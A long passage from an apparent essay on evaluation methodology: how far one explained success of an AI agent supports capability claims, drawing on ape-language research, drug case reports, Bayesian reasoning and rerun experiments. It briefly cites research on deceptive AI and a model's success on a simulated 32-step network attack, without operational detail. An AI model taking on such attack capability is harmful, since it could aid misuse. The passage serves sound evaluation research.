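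Repeated success cannot replace an explanation. A model that has memorised a test will pass it repeatedly by the same mechanism, but it would be a mistake to describe that capability as reasoning. Harding and Sharadin allow that such a model has a narrower ability, which may be all that a user needs. For example, someone who has memorised every vase that comes through one auction house can detect forgeries there but may fail elsewhere.

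The boundary of the system is partly a matter of convention. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the function that turns a list of tokens into scores for the next one. They treat the prompt, the method of picking tokens and any filters as background conditions. In general, they say, whatever stays fixed in every evaluation of a model may count as part of it. If a filter blocked every harmful output, the model would still have its harmful capability, but the product as a whole would not.

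By this convention, the notes file is a condition, not part of the model. Whether it counts as part of the system being evaluated depends on what the evaluator is making a claim about. If the evaluator wrote the note, the evaluator supplied the missing idea, and the agent found the note, saw that it applied and followed it. If the agent wrote the note during earlier work, the idea was its own, and the evaluator could credit the agent and its memory together. In the first case, saying "the agent can solve this task" would mislead even if the agent succeeded every time, because a reader would assume the agent had worked out the missing step.

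### Whether it would work again

Ji and colleagues measured how well an agent's first attempt at a world predicts later ones. For DeepSeek and Gemini, 49 of 70 later episodes (70%) succeeded after a first success, and 16 of 250 (6%) succeeded after a first failure. For GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the counts were 34 of 40 (85%) and 12 of 40 (30%).

One success was therefore quite informative. DeepSeek and Gemini solved about 20% of the further episodes overall, but 70% of those that followed a first success. The other 30% failed even though the agent had the same world, tools and budget, and only the random noise in the measurements and in the agent itself had changed. The 70 cases come from 35 first successes, each followed by two more episodes, so they are not 70 independent tests.

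These figures should not be applied to an episode chosen because it succeeded, because Ji and colleagues followed up every first attempt. An evaluator who tries a task ten times and publishes the one success has already seen nine failures. In the notes example, the agent's own success rate with the file is 3 in 10, so no figure from another benchmark is needed.

A known mechanism can give a stronger reason than a bare count to expect the same result, but only if its steps work reliably. The chain in the notes example has five steps, from getting stuck to finishing the task. If each step succeeded 80% of the time when the agent reached it, the whole chain would succeed 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The transcript of the successful episode would look the same whether each step worked 80% of the time or every time.

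Explaining the episode does help with steps that hardly vary. If carrying out the note means running a fixed command on an unchanged program, one demonstration is nearly enough to show that the command works. An evaluator can also save a script that an agent wrote and run it again without the agent, so the only remaining doubt is whether the agent would write the script again. Another option is to narrow the stated conditions, for instance to runs in which the agent has already opened the file, and measure the success rate from that point.

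Another experiment by Ji and colleagues is close to a large-scale version of the notes file. After an agent had investigated one world, fresh copies of it investigated a related world that shared part of the first world's equations. Some copies started with the equations from the first investigation, some with the true equations of the first world, and some with nothing. Agents with correct equations solved the related world in 15 of 42 episodes, and agents without them solved it in 5 of 64. In a control world without the shared part, the counts were 2 of 42 and 1 of 64, so the equations seem to have helped only where they applied.

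The information had to be right to help. When an agent had failed to solve the first world, its equations led to a solution of the related world in only 1 of 29 studies, compared with 7 of 30 for the true equations. But agents with correct equations still failed in 27 of 42 episodes. The mechanism in this experiment was a feature of the simulated world, not the cause of an earlier success, so the result bears on the fourth premise only indirectly. It does show that an agent may have the right information without being able to use it reliably.

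An explanation may also fit only the recorded run. In one UNSATZ world, DeepSeek revised its equations for two competing populations and cut the error on its existing data by 76%. On new tests the error rose from 0.29 to 126, because the revised equations made one population grow without limit above a level that the data had never reached. An evaluator can make the same mistake when fitting an explanation to a single transcript.

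A mechanism is enough to establish the fourth premise when its steps hardly vary and the evaluator knows which conditions they depend on. Most mechanisms that include a language model's decisions have at least one step that does vary, and the evaluator has to measure that step's success rate over repeated runs.

### The lesson of ape language

Summerfield and colleagues fear that research on deceptive AI relies on striking episodes, as ape-language research once did. In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised the chimpanzee Washoe like a child, and she learned to use 132 signs in a few years. Francine Patterson's gorilla Koko learned more than 1,000 signs and appeared to invent combinations for new objects. Patterson called herself Koko's mother, and her collaborators regularly accused her of reading too much into the signs and picking the best anecdotes for the press.

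Researchers who taught apes to sign recorded the most impressive feats without working out how often something similar would occur by chance. Herb Terrace, who had raised great hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim, proposed a duller explanation. The animals had learned that a stream of signs for things they wanted brought food or tickles sooner. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a repeated request for an orange, with none of the structure of a human sentence. After Terrace published his results, funders withdrew from the field.

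An older case, and the best-known example of a misattributed success, is Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by stamping a hoof in the early 20th century. By changing the test conditions, investigators found that the trainer was unknowingly signalling the answer through his own breathing. The third premise failed because the trainer was doing the arithmetic. Hans had succeeded repeatedly under the stated conditions, but those included the trainer's presence, so more trials of the same kind would only have strengthened the illusion.

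Summerfield and colleagues anticipate the reply that anecdotes can reasonably measure capacity when the worst case is what matters. They answer that an unrepeated episode may reflect random variation. If a tennis player calls a good serve out, we need to see whether she does it repeatedly before accusing her of cheating.

The tennis example works for cheating, a claim about tendency, but it is less convincing for capability. If the same player hits one serve at 200 kilometres an hour, we have learned something about what she can do, because people don't hit such serves by accident. How much a single success shows about capability depends on how easily luck could have produced it. Washoe's "water bird" could have been luck, since each of the two signs made sense separately. Claude Mythos Preview's completion of a 32-step attack on AISI's simulated network is much harder to put down to luck,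 since a long series of dependent steps had to go right. Yet the model finished in only 3 of 10 attempts, so it could complete the attack, but not reliably.

AI evaluators also have an advantage that Terrace lacked, because they can save an agent's state and rerun an episode from that point many times with changed inputs. Nobody could return Washoe to the moment before she saw the swan and show her a duck on dry land instead. This reply defends explained episodes, not anecdotes in general, and it depends on someone doing the reruns.

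Summerfield and colleagues grant that models differ from apes in how quickly they change. Models improve every few months, so a study with every possible control may appear too late to matter. They therefore accept that early, rougher reports are sometimes justified. They are less willing to accept severe possible harm as a reason to relax the standard of evidence, because they think doing so invites bias and damages the credibility of the whole field.

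Summerfield and colleagues give a weaker answer to the objection that a capability for deception is dangerous whether or not a model tends to use it. They agree that the capability creates a risk, but consider it a risk of a different order, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. However, those people may include criminals. For misuse by people, a compliant model with a dangerous capability may be the main worry, so a well-explained demonstration of that capability deserves attention even if the model never shows it unprompted.

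### Why a failed run shows less

A single success rules out some claims that a model can't do a task. A failure is harder to interpret because the agent may have refused, misread the prompt, run out of budget or had bad luck. In UNSATZ, Qwen 3.8 Max reached its context or output limit in 40 of 80 episodes. A failure caused by such a limit is poor evidence of what the model could do with a higher one.

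Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence from performance because a skilled person can still fail. Someone who is good at spotting forgeries may miss one because he is distracted or the light is bad. Harding and Sharadin note that changes in prompting, such as adding worked examples or asking a model to reason step by step, have improved results on many tasks, though the model's underlying capability presumably did not change. They would also discard any output that was not an attempt at the task, so a refusal would not count as a failure.

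Under their definition, a model has a capability if there is some set of conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it tries. An evaluator needs to find only one such set to show that the model has the capability, but would have to rule out every set to show that the model lacks it. Nobody can test every prompt and harness, so a claim of incapacity is always provisional.

A failed run can still predict the next run very well. In Ji and colleagues' experiment, a first failure by DeepSeek or Gemini was followed by another failure 94% of the time, and for these agents failures predicted later results better than successes did. Most of the worlds were too hard for them in that setup. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were nearer the threshold for success on many worlds, and 30% of their episodes after a first failure succeeded. These figures don't measure what any of the agents could have done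 with a different harness.

Similarly, the ten failures without the notes file make a success rate above 31% implausible for this agent with this prompt, budget and set of tools. They do not show that the agent needs notes to solve the task, because a better prompt or a larger budget might have let it find the missing step without them. Failures under several well-chosen prompts and budgets would be stronger evidence that it needs notes, provided the evaluator reported which ones they tried.

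## How far one explained case should change a belief

Doctors have argued for decades over how much weight to give a single well-described case. Trials done before a drug reaches the market are usually too small to reveal rare harms. Stricker and Psaty (2004), in *Detection, verification, and quantification of adverse drug reactions*, put their size at up to 1,000 patients. The first warning therefore tends to be a case report, in which a doctor describes one or a few patients who fell ill after taking the drug. Venning (1983), in *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III*, traced the discovery of 18 important drug reactions and found that the first alerts were almost always anecdotal.

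A patient who falls ill after taking a drug might have fallen ill anyway, just as an agent that takes the right step after reading a note might have taken it without the note. Evidence-based medicine therefore ranks case reports near the bottom of its hierarchy, far below randomised trials. In *Anecdotes as evidence*, Aronson (2003) called for guidelines on writing case reports. A few kinds of case are still convincing on their own.

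### Reactions that one patient can prove

*Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence* (Aronson and Hauben, 2006) describes four kinds of drug reaction that a doctor can establish with certainty, or close to it, in a single patient.

In one kind of case, the drug itself is found in the damaged tissue. For example, a patient taking triamterene may develop a urinary stone that chemical analysis shows is almost entirely triamterene. That stone could not have formed without the drug. In another kind, the place or pattern of the injury suggests the drug caused it, as when a chemotherapy drug leaks out of a vein and damages the tissue around it.

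A third kind is harm that a test can reproduce. For example, some drugs make the skin react to light. A doctor can put the drug on a patch of skin, shine ultraviolet light on it, and compare the result with patches that got only the drug or only the light. The last kind is infection with an organism in the product. BCG, for example, consists of live bacteria. If a patient develops sepsis after treatment, a laboratory can check whether the same bacteria caused it.

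In each of these cases the drug leaves a trace that hardly anything else could have left. Aronson and Hauben compare this to catching a culprit at the scene or finding his DNA there. The usual methods of judging a case rely more on whether the illness began after the patient took the drug, faded when they stopped, and came back when they took it again.

Even a distinctive trace can mislead. If a stone contains only a little triamterene, the drug may have settled on it after it began forming. Aronson and Hauben call such a drug an innocent bystander. A reaction at an injection site may come from latex in the cartridge, in which case it is evidence against the product as a whole, not the drug.

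A note can leave a trace in what an agent does after reading it. Suppose the note tells the agent to save its work under a long random file name that appears nowhere else, and the agent's next command uses that name. The name must have come from the note. An evaluator could plant such a marker on purpose. The marker would prove that the note's text reached the command, but not that the agent needed the note, because an agent that had already worked out the missing step might still copy the file name.

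Aronson and Hauben add that even these reactions need further studies to quantify the risk. One stone made of triamterene proves that the drug can cause stones, but a doctor deciding whether to prescribe it also needs to know how many patients will get one.

### How case reports fared later

Venning (1982), in *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, followed up reports that four leading medical journals published in 1963. Of the 52 that were first alerts to a suspected reaction, 47 were anecdotal and five came from deliberate studies.

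Venning judged 28 of the 47 reports convincing as they stood. In 14, the type of reaction left little doubt that the drug was the cause, for instance because patients collapsed immediately after receiving it or because the damage was where it had been applied. The other 14 had good supporting arguments. In five, the reaction had returned when the patient took the drug again (rechallenge). In eight, existing knowledge of the drug or its relatives made the reaction likely. The last report described five patients who developed Fanconi syndrome, a kidney disorder, after taking degraded tetracycline, an antibiotic. Both the syndrome and the use of degraded tetracycline are so unusual that five coincidences were hard to believe.

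That left 19 reports that needed verification, and 18 years later only seven had been verified. Of the other 12, eight concerned rare disorders, mostly of the blood, each reported in a single patient. No further cases were published, so the drug either did not cause the disorder or did so only extremely rarely. The remaining four concerned common conditions, such as hair loss in women taking the contraceptive pill. More reports of hair loss appeared, but they could not show whether the pill was the cause, because many women lose hair without taking it.

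Adding the 28 convincing reports to the seven verified later gives 35 correct reports out of 47, or about three quarters, which Stricker and Psaty consider satisfactory. But of the 19 reports that did not already contain good evidence, only 7 were later verified (37%, with an exact 95% interval of 16% to 62%), and Venning thought regulators should not act on reports of that sort. The second figure is more useful to someone assessing a new and unconvincing report. The first is also weaker because it counts the 28 as correct on the strength of their own arguments. Venning acknowledged that a larger set of reports would be needed to find out whether such arguments predict later verification.

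An unconvincing report may still be right. One of the seven that researchers later verified linked the contraceptive pill to heart attacks. A heart attack caused by the pill looks like any other, so no single patient could have proved the link. The first study to verify the link came seven years after the report, and general acceptance took 13 years.

In *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, Loke, Price and colleagues (2006) collected 63 new suspected reactions that five journals had published in 1997. About six years later, nobody had evaluated 52 of them in any detail, and controlled studies supported only three. Loke and colleagues conclude that case reports are of limited value, but their numbers mostly reflect a lack of follow-up, not suspicions that were tested and found wrong. Case reports also have large consequences without any follow-up. According to Stricker and Psaty,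 most drugs withdrawn for safety reasons are withdrawn on the basis of case reports and small series alone.

### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

A case can also mislead when its explanation is correct. After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Some drugs suppress these beats, and doctors hoped this would prevent sudden deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this by randomly assigning patients to a drug or a placebo. It enrolled only patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed.

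Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients who received flecainide or encainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 who received a placebo. That is 8.3% against 3.5%, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

Before the trial, any doctor who examined one of these patients could have watched the drug suppress the extra beats. The observation and the explanation were both accurate, but it was a mistake to assume that fewer extra beats meant a longer life.

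A single death would not have exposed the mistake either. Stricker and Psaty cite arrhythmia caused by antiarrhythmic drugs as a harm that doctors may miss because it looks like the disease they are treating. The lower bound on the probability of causation (1 − *p*₀/*p*₁), applied to the CAST figures, implies that at least 58% of the deaths among treated patients would not have happened without the drugs, but nobody could have identified which deaths those were.

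The transcript in the notes example, like the record of a patient whose extra heartbeats have stopped, shows that one stage of the process worked as intended.

### Whether a causal claim needs both kinds of evidence

Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argue that the health sciences base causal claims on two kinds of evidence. Evidence of mechanism shows how the cause could produce the effect, and evidence of difference-making shows that the effect becomes more or less common when the cause is present. Under the usual form of the Russo–Williamson thesis, researchers normally need both to establish a causal claim.

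CAST illustrates why a mechanism is not enough, but it is also an objection to the other half of the thesis. The investigators reported that they did not know how the drugs had caused the extra deaths, yet the trial left very little doubt that the drugs had caused them. *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011) discusses the general view, called the "black box" stance, that epidemiologists can and should infer causes from their data without worrying about mechanisms. The paper rejects the opposite view, that inferring a cause is justified only when someone has identified the mechanism.

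Defenders of the thesis can reply that it requires only evidence that some mechanism exists, not a full account of it. Everyone knew that flecainide and encainide act on the rhythm of the heart, so a fatal effect on that rhythm was never mysterious. This reply saves the thesis but makes its requirement for a mechanism very easy to meet. Text in a file can obviously influence an agent that reads it, so we know of a mechanism by which notes might help before anyone runs the experiment. The successful transcript also shows that the mechanism ran to completion at least once. The evaluator still lacks enough evidence that the notes make a difference, since 3 successes in 10 runs against 0 in 10 could easily be chance.

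The stone made of triamterene is consistent with the thesis because the case contains an implicit comparison. We know what would have happened without the drug, because a stone made of a drug cannot form in someone who hasn't taken it. Most single cases lack that knowledge, so anyone who relies on one has to estimate how often the same trace would appear if the supposed cause had done nothing.

### Tests for explaining a single case

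Political scientists often study events that happened only once, such as a particular war or election, and have developed ways to grade the evidence within a single case. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sets out four tests, which differ in whether failing rules out a hypothesis and whether passing is enough to confirm it. All four can be applied to the claim that the note supplied the missing step in the successful run.

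- **Hoop test.** The claim has to pass, but passing does not confirm it. The agent must have opened the file before it took the step. If it took the step first, the claim is false.
- **Smoking-gun test.** Passing confirms the claim, but failing does not refute it. The random file name in the agent's command would be a smoking gun. Its absence would only weaken the claim a little, because the agent could have followed the note under a different file name.
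- **Doubly decisive test.** Passing confirms the claim and failing refutes it. If the missing step were to enter a random password found only in the note, an agent that entered the password must have got it there, and an agent that finished without it did not rely on the note for that step.
- **Straw-in-the-wind test.** The result shifts the balance slightly either way. A remark by the agent that it will look around for anything useful is evidence of this sort.

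Collier illustrates the method with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which someone drugs a stable boy by hiding opium in his curried mutton. A stranger named Simpson is the main suspect. Holmes reasons that the culprit needed a dish strong enough to hide the taste, and that Simpson had no say in what the household ate that night. The hypothesis that Simpson did it therefore fails a hoop test, which rules it out.

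Collier warned against applying the four categories rigidly, and in an addendum of 2019 recommended newer work that replaces them with a continuous scale based on Bayes' theorem. The theorem describes how a piece of evidence should change a belief:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio for a trace is the probability of finding it if the claim is true divided by the probability of finding it if the claim is false. If the analyst looks for the trace and doesn't find it, the ratio uses the probabilities of not finding it instead.

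The table gives invented values for each test. In every row, the analyst starts by giving the claim a probability of 0.3.

| Test | Chance of the trace if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief if the trace is found | Belief if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Hoop | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Smoking gun | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
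| Doubly decisive | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

A smoking gun is strong evidence because the trace is much rarer when the claim is false than when it is true. The trace need not be common even when the claim is true. Aronson and Hauben's four kinds of reaction are extreme smoking guns, since the trace would almost never appear without the drug.

### One trace in one transcript

Suppose that before reading any transcripts, an evaluator thinks there is a 0.3 probability that the notes file raises the agent's success rate. In the trace, the agent gets stuck, opens the file, immediately carries out the step in the note and finishes the task. The evaluator expects this sequence in 40% of runs if the file helps and in 4% if it doesn't, because an agent will occasionally open the file just before a step it was going to take anyway.

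The evaluator reads one transcript, and it contains the trace. The likelihood ratio is 0.4 / 0.04 = 10. The prior odds were 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43, so the posterior odds are about 4.3. On these assumptions, a single run raises the probability that the claim is true from 0.3 to 4.3 / 5.3, or about 0.81.

The result depends heavily on what "doesn't help" includes. The 4% figure assumes that the agent makes no real use of a file that doesn't help. But the file might also make some runs succeed and as many others fail, and the trace would then appear as often as if the file helped overall. If this possibility accounts for a quarter of the probability that the file doesn't help, the chance of the trace rises from 0.04 to 0.13 (0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.4). The likelihood ratio falls to about 3.1 and the final probability to 0.57.

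The doctors who trusted antiarrhythmic drugs had a more severe version of this problem. The extra beats would disappear whether the drug prevented deaths or caused them, so seeing them disappear had a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the claim that the drug saved lives. Similarly, a trace can be strong evidence that a note supplied a step but weak evidence that notes raise the success rate.

### One trace in twenty transcripts

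Now suppose that analysts have twenty independent runs with the file. They search all twenty transcripts for the trace and report only that at least one contains it. If the file helps, the chance of finding at least one trace is 1 − 0.6²⁰, which is above 0.9999. If it doesn't, the chance is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 0.56. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.8, so a reader who began at 0.3 should end at about 0.43.

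The ratio is so low because the analysts would probably have found such a transcript even if the file did nothing. With the original values of 0.4 and 0.04, the ratio falls quickly as the search grows:

| Transcripts searched | Likelihood ratio for "at least one shows the trace" | Belief, starting from 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 0.43 |
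| 100 | 1.02 | 0.30 |

The number of transcripts searched is therefore part of the evidence. A reader who doesn't know it cannot tell whether to raise their belief from 0.3 to 0.81 or leave it at 0.3. Unread transcripts don't affect the ratio. If the analysts had picked one of the twenty transcripts at random, read only that one and found the trace, the ratio would still be 10.

Reporting how many of the twenty transcripts contained the trace would be far more informative than reporting that at least one did. About eight should contain it if the file helps, and about one if it doesn't. Finding exactly four would raise the belief from 0.3 to 0.70, while finding exactly three would lower it to 0.13. Finding exactly one would lower it to less than 0.001, so the full set of results would be strong evidence against the claim even though it includes the striking transcript. That last figure depends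 heavily on the assumption that a helpful file would leave the trace in 40% of runs. If a helpful file left it in only 10%, one trace in twenty would lower the belief only slightly, to 0.24.

Searching for many kinds of trace has a similar effect to searching many transcripts. If analysts would be impressed by any of ten unrelated sequences, each with a 4% chance of occurring by coincidence, about a third of transcripts would contain at least one. The same problem is well documented in drug safety, where researchers can search large databases of voluntary reports for events that appear unusually often with a particular drug. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, point out that free online calculators let researchers run hundreds of such comparisons in a short time and publish the ones that stand out. The databases also lack a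 denominator, because they count reports and not the people who took the drug. Of 56 suspected new reactions that researchers had published from such searches, none had a confirming study, and a later study of one had found no association.

A case report is also usually selected from a very large number of patients, even if its author saw only one. Stricker and Psaty calculate that if 1% of people in the United Kingdom take a drug in a given year, it has about 600,000 users. An illness that strikes 1 person in 10,000 each year for unrelated reasons would strike about 60 of them, and any of their doctors might write a report. This explains much of the pattern in Venning's review, where further reports of hair loss meant little because so many women on the pill would have lost hair anyway.

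A sufficiently distinctive trace remains strong evidence even when it was found by searching many cases. If a random file name had a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a command by coincidence, the chance of finding such a coincidence in twenty transcripts would still be only about 1 in 50,000. Likewise, a kidney stone made of the drug triamterene is equally convincing evidence that the drug caused it whether it is found in the first patient or the 600,000th.

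### Why a run is easier to retest than a patient

The analogy between patients and runs holds for most of this reasoning, but it breaks down when someone wants to repeat the case.

Rechallenge is the closest a doctor can come to a rerun, and Venning considered it the most satisfactory basis for establishing a cause. Aronson and Hauben note that the evidence is stronger still if the patient doesn't know which dose contains the drug, or if the doctor compares it with a placebo. But rechallenge is never an exact rerun, because the patient has recovered in the meantime and may have become more or less sensitive to the drug. It may also be unethical if the first reaction was dangerous.

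These limits make the results of rechallenge hard to interpret. *Unknown adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reports in a hospital setting* followed 295 suspected drug-reaction pairs that were not previously known. Follow-up tests strengthened the suspicion in 54 pairs and ruled it out in 13. Patients received the suspected drug again on 62 occasions, and the study mentions only one recurrence, which involved a drug from the same therapeutic group. Doctors presumably gave a drug again mostly when they already doubted that it was to blame, so the scarcity of recurrences doesn't show that nearly all the suspicions were wrong.

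An evaluator who can restore the run accurately can choose which cases to retest without worrying about the agent's health. Unlike a patient, the agent does not remember the first attempt. An AI case report without reruns is therefore harder to excuse than a medical one without rechallenge.

Doctors have an advantage over evaluators because they know a lot about how drugs behave. The report that Venning reviewed described only two patients whose livers had been damaged by phenoxypropazine, an antidepressant. But five chemically related drugs had already caused the same damage, so two cases were convincing, and the drug left the market. The 4% in the worked example was a guess because evaluators have no comparable theory of how agents respond to notes, and developers replace models so often that experience with one may not carry over to the next.

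An evaluator can replace the guess with a measurement by giving the agent a placebo note in a separate set of runs and counting how often it takes the missing step straight after opening the file. Small samples are again a problem. If the coincidence never occurs in ten runs, its true rate could still be as high as 31%, and the likelihood ratio could be as low as 1.3 instead of 10. It would take 91 runs without a coincidence to bring the upper limit down to 4%. A planted marker, such as a random file name, needs far fewer runs because it makes coincidence almost impossible, but it can show only that the agent used the note's text.

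## Measuring the mechanism instead of the final score

A note can help only in runs where the agent opens the file when it needs what the note contains. In other runs the note does not affect the outcome, and including them makes its effect harder to see. An evaluator who starts runs from the point where the note could matter may be able to detect its effect with far fewer runs.

Suppose the evaluator saves the state of the successful run just before the agent opens the file, confirms that restored copies behave like the original, and continues the run from that point 40 times. The file contains the real note in 20 continuations and a placebo in the other 20. The agent finishes the task 14 times with the real note and twice with the placebo. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.0002, and a 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from about 30 to 77 percentage points.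 If the true rates are 70% and 10%, 12 continuations of each kind would have had an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, give a formal definition of this kind of local effect, which they call a blip:

*b*(*h*) = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *h*]

Here *h* is everything that happened in the run before the intervention, *Y*(1) is the final outcome with the intervention, and *Y*(0) is the final outcome without it. E is the average over everything random that follows. In the notes example, the intervention is supplying the real note, and the estimated local effect is 60 points.

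The size of a local effect also depends on what happens later in the run. If the agent can reopen the file and find the real note, the placebo has only delayed when the agent reads it. The evaluator therefore has to decide whether to keep the placebo in place until the end of the run, and report that choice.

### From one state to all runs

To convert the local effect to an overall one, the evaluator needs to know how many runs reach a state like the saved one. Suppose 30% do, and that a few of the other runs succeed whether or not the note is available:

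| Of every 100 runs | Succeed with the note | Succeed without it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 that reach such a state | 21 | 3 |
| 70 that do not | 2 | 2 |
| All 100 | 23 | 5 |

The local effect of 60 points becomes an overall effect of 18 points (0.3 × 60). Detecting a difference between 5% and 23% in full runs would take about 54 runs in each arm at 80% power, or somewhat more with Fisher's test.

The table assumes that the file makes no difference to the 70 runs that never reach such a state. Here the file could do little harm, because only two of those runs succeed without it. On an easier task, where half of them would succeed without the file, a distracting file could cancel its own benefit by lowering that share to 24%.

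The table also assumes that the file doesn't change how many runs reach the state. An agent that knows it has notes may open them at once instead of exploring, and then the two arms differ before the saved point. Sawarni and colleagues warn that adding up local effects does not generally give the benefit of intervening throughout a run, because an early intervention changes which states the agent reaches later.

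The evaluator also has to estimate the 30%. If three of the ten runs with the file reached such a state, the 95% interval for the share is 7% to 65%. The overall effect could then be anywhere from 4 to 39 points, even if the local effect were known to be exactly 60. With 30 runs out of 100, the range would narrow to between 13 and 24 points. But 100 runs is nearly as many as the full experiment needs, and those in which the agent never opens the file have to continue to the end. Repeated continuations take little compute to show whether the note matters at one point, but they save much less when the evaluator wants to know how much the file helps overall.

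The 60 points may also be specific to the saved state. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) gives an example from a physics puzzle in which a catapult launches a ball. In one setup the solution bounces the ball off a deflector, so removing the deflector causes failure, while shrinking the red ball that triggers the launch makes no difference. In another setup the solution launches the ball directly, so removing the deflector makes no difference, while shrinking the red ball causes failure. Similarly, a note about one method would matter a great deal, but only to a run that had chosen that method.

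Forty continuations of one state cannot show this variation, so the evaluator could save states from many runs and continue each state with and without the note. These should include failed runs, because a state saved from a successful run may have been unusually promising. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) does something similar for agents that search for documents. It deletes one of the ten documents in a list of search results, continues the run from there, and repeats this for every document at every search step.

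Sawarni and colleagues avoid saved states by randomising the intervention during ordinary runs. In the notes example, the harness would randomly supply either the real note or the placebo when the agent opened the file. If 30% of runs reached that point, 80 runs would give 24 openings, or about 12 with each version. The 80 runs are fewer than the 108 full runs needed for the direct comparison, and the result would be an average over the states that runs reach. They are still far more than the single run needed for repeated continuations, so most of the reduction in runs from using continuations comes from studying only one state.

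Sawarni and colleagues applied their method to three benchmarks and found that effects varied substantially between states. In one benchmark, having a reviewer check an agent's action before it was carried out helped with several kinds of customer order. In another, the effect of review depended on the agent and the skill being tested.

### Testing one component of an agent

The same dilution can hide a broken component. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. They wrote 238 tests, most of them grouped by component, then disabled one component at a time and ran the tests again. The tests don't call a language model, so they give the same result every time. Five of the seven faults had these effects:

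| Component disabled | Change in overall pass rate | Change in that component's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting out-of-scope requests | −1.7 points | −36 points |
| Detecting the customer's intent | −4.2 points | −25 points |
| Deciding when to escalate | −4.6 points | −50 points |
| Splitting a request into sub-goals | −5.9 points | −91 points |
| Identifying the items a customer names | −26.5 points | −95 points |

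Six of the seven faults lowered the overall pass rate by only 1.7 to 5.9 points, while the pass rate on tests for the disabled component fell by 25 to 91 points. The exception, the last fault in the table, affected many other components because they rely on knowing which items the customer means.

The overall changes are small mostly because the affected tests are a small share of the total. Four of the 11 tests for out-of-scope requests failed, which is 36% of that group but only 1.7% of all 238 tests. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a Starbucks menu and only 16 tests, the same faults lowered the overall pass rate by 6 to 38 percentage points.

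Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disabling a component was almost certain to make its own tests fail, since they had written those tests to check it. They consider it more informative that most of the damage was limited to those tests. Of the 19 groups that contained tests, the disabled component's group was the worst affected for five of the seven faults and among the three worst for all seven.

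Zhang and colleagues had chosen those faults themselves, and the tests did less well on real ones. When they restored two faults from the agent's history, no test group's results changed. In a more serious incident, the agent had failed to place about half of the orders that customers explicitly confirmed. An automated judge's overall score barely moved, and people found the problem only by reviewing conversations exhaustively. The test group that should have covered this behaviour was empty, as was the group for the agent's memory.

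An evaluator could divide the notes mechanism in the same way and test whether the agent opens the file, recognises a relevant note and carries out the step correctly. Each part involves the language model, so each test would need repeated runs. The tests could show which part was unreliable, but the evaluator would still have to find out how much each part affected the final result.

### Successful and failed runs of the same task

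An evaluator who cannot intervene can still compare what the agent did in successful and failed runs. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) used data from Toolathlon, a benchmark where 22 models attempted 108 practical tasks three times each. In 515 cases, the same model both succeeded and failed at the same task. Comparing runs within each case keeps the model and the task fixed, and pooling the cases makes up for having only three runs per case.

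For each task, Lee identified the usual tools, meaning those that appeared in more than half of successful runs by models from other families. Lee then measured how closely each run matched this set by dividing the number of tools in both the run and the set by the number in either. If the usual set has three tools and an agent uses those three plus one more, the score is 3/4.

In the 488 cases for which Lee could define a usual set, successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed runs of the same model on the same task (95% interval 0.043 to 0.077). In Lee's statistical model, a difference of that size corresponds to a success rate about 5.3 percentage points higher. An unusual tool call also made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual.

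Lee interprets this as evidence that leaving the usual path causes failure. This interpretation depends on the randomness in a run being unrelated to how well the run would otherwise have gone. That is plausible at the start, because every run has the same model and instructions, but less convincing once the run is under way. Misreading an error message may lead an agent both to use unusual tools and to fail, and an agent that is already failing may try unusual tools because the usual ones haven't worked. Lee accepts that an unobserved difference between runs could cause both the tool choices and the outcome.

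Lee found no significant difference between successful and failed runs in the first half, and concludes that agents drift away gradually instead of making one decisive early mistake. But we would also expect the difference to appear late if agents turned to unusual tools after getting into trouble, so the timing does not establish that drift causes failure.

Lee's illustrative example fits the gradual account poorly. Two runs of the same model made identical choices for five steps. One finished at the sixth step, while the other chose a different tool there and made another 32 unusual calls without recovering. Their scores differed by 0.694, more than ten times the average difference. A reader who saw only this pair would misjudge both the size and the timing of the typical difference.

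Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs that had strayed furthest by the three-quarter point would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Nobody has tested this estimate, which depends on restarted runs following the usual path as closely as successful runs do. Lee proposes a direct experiment that would split runs at that point, leave one branch alone and steer the other back towards the usual tools. This would measure a local effect of the kind described above.

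### More information from each episode

An agent that fails at the last step gets the same pass/fail result as one that fails at the first. On AISI's 32-step attack, Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 finished none, the same result as in the notes example. AISI also reports the average number of steps completed, which was 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6.

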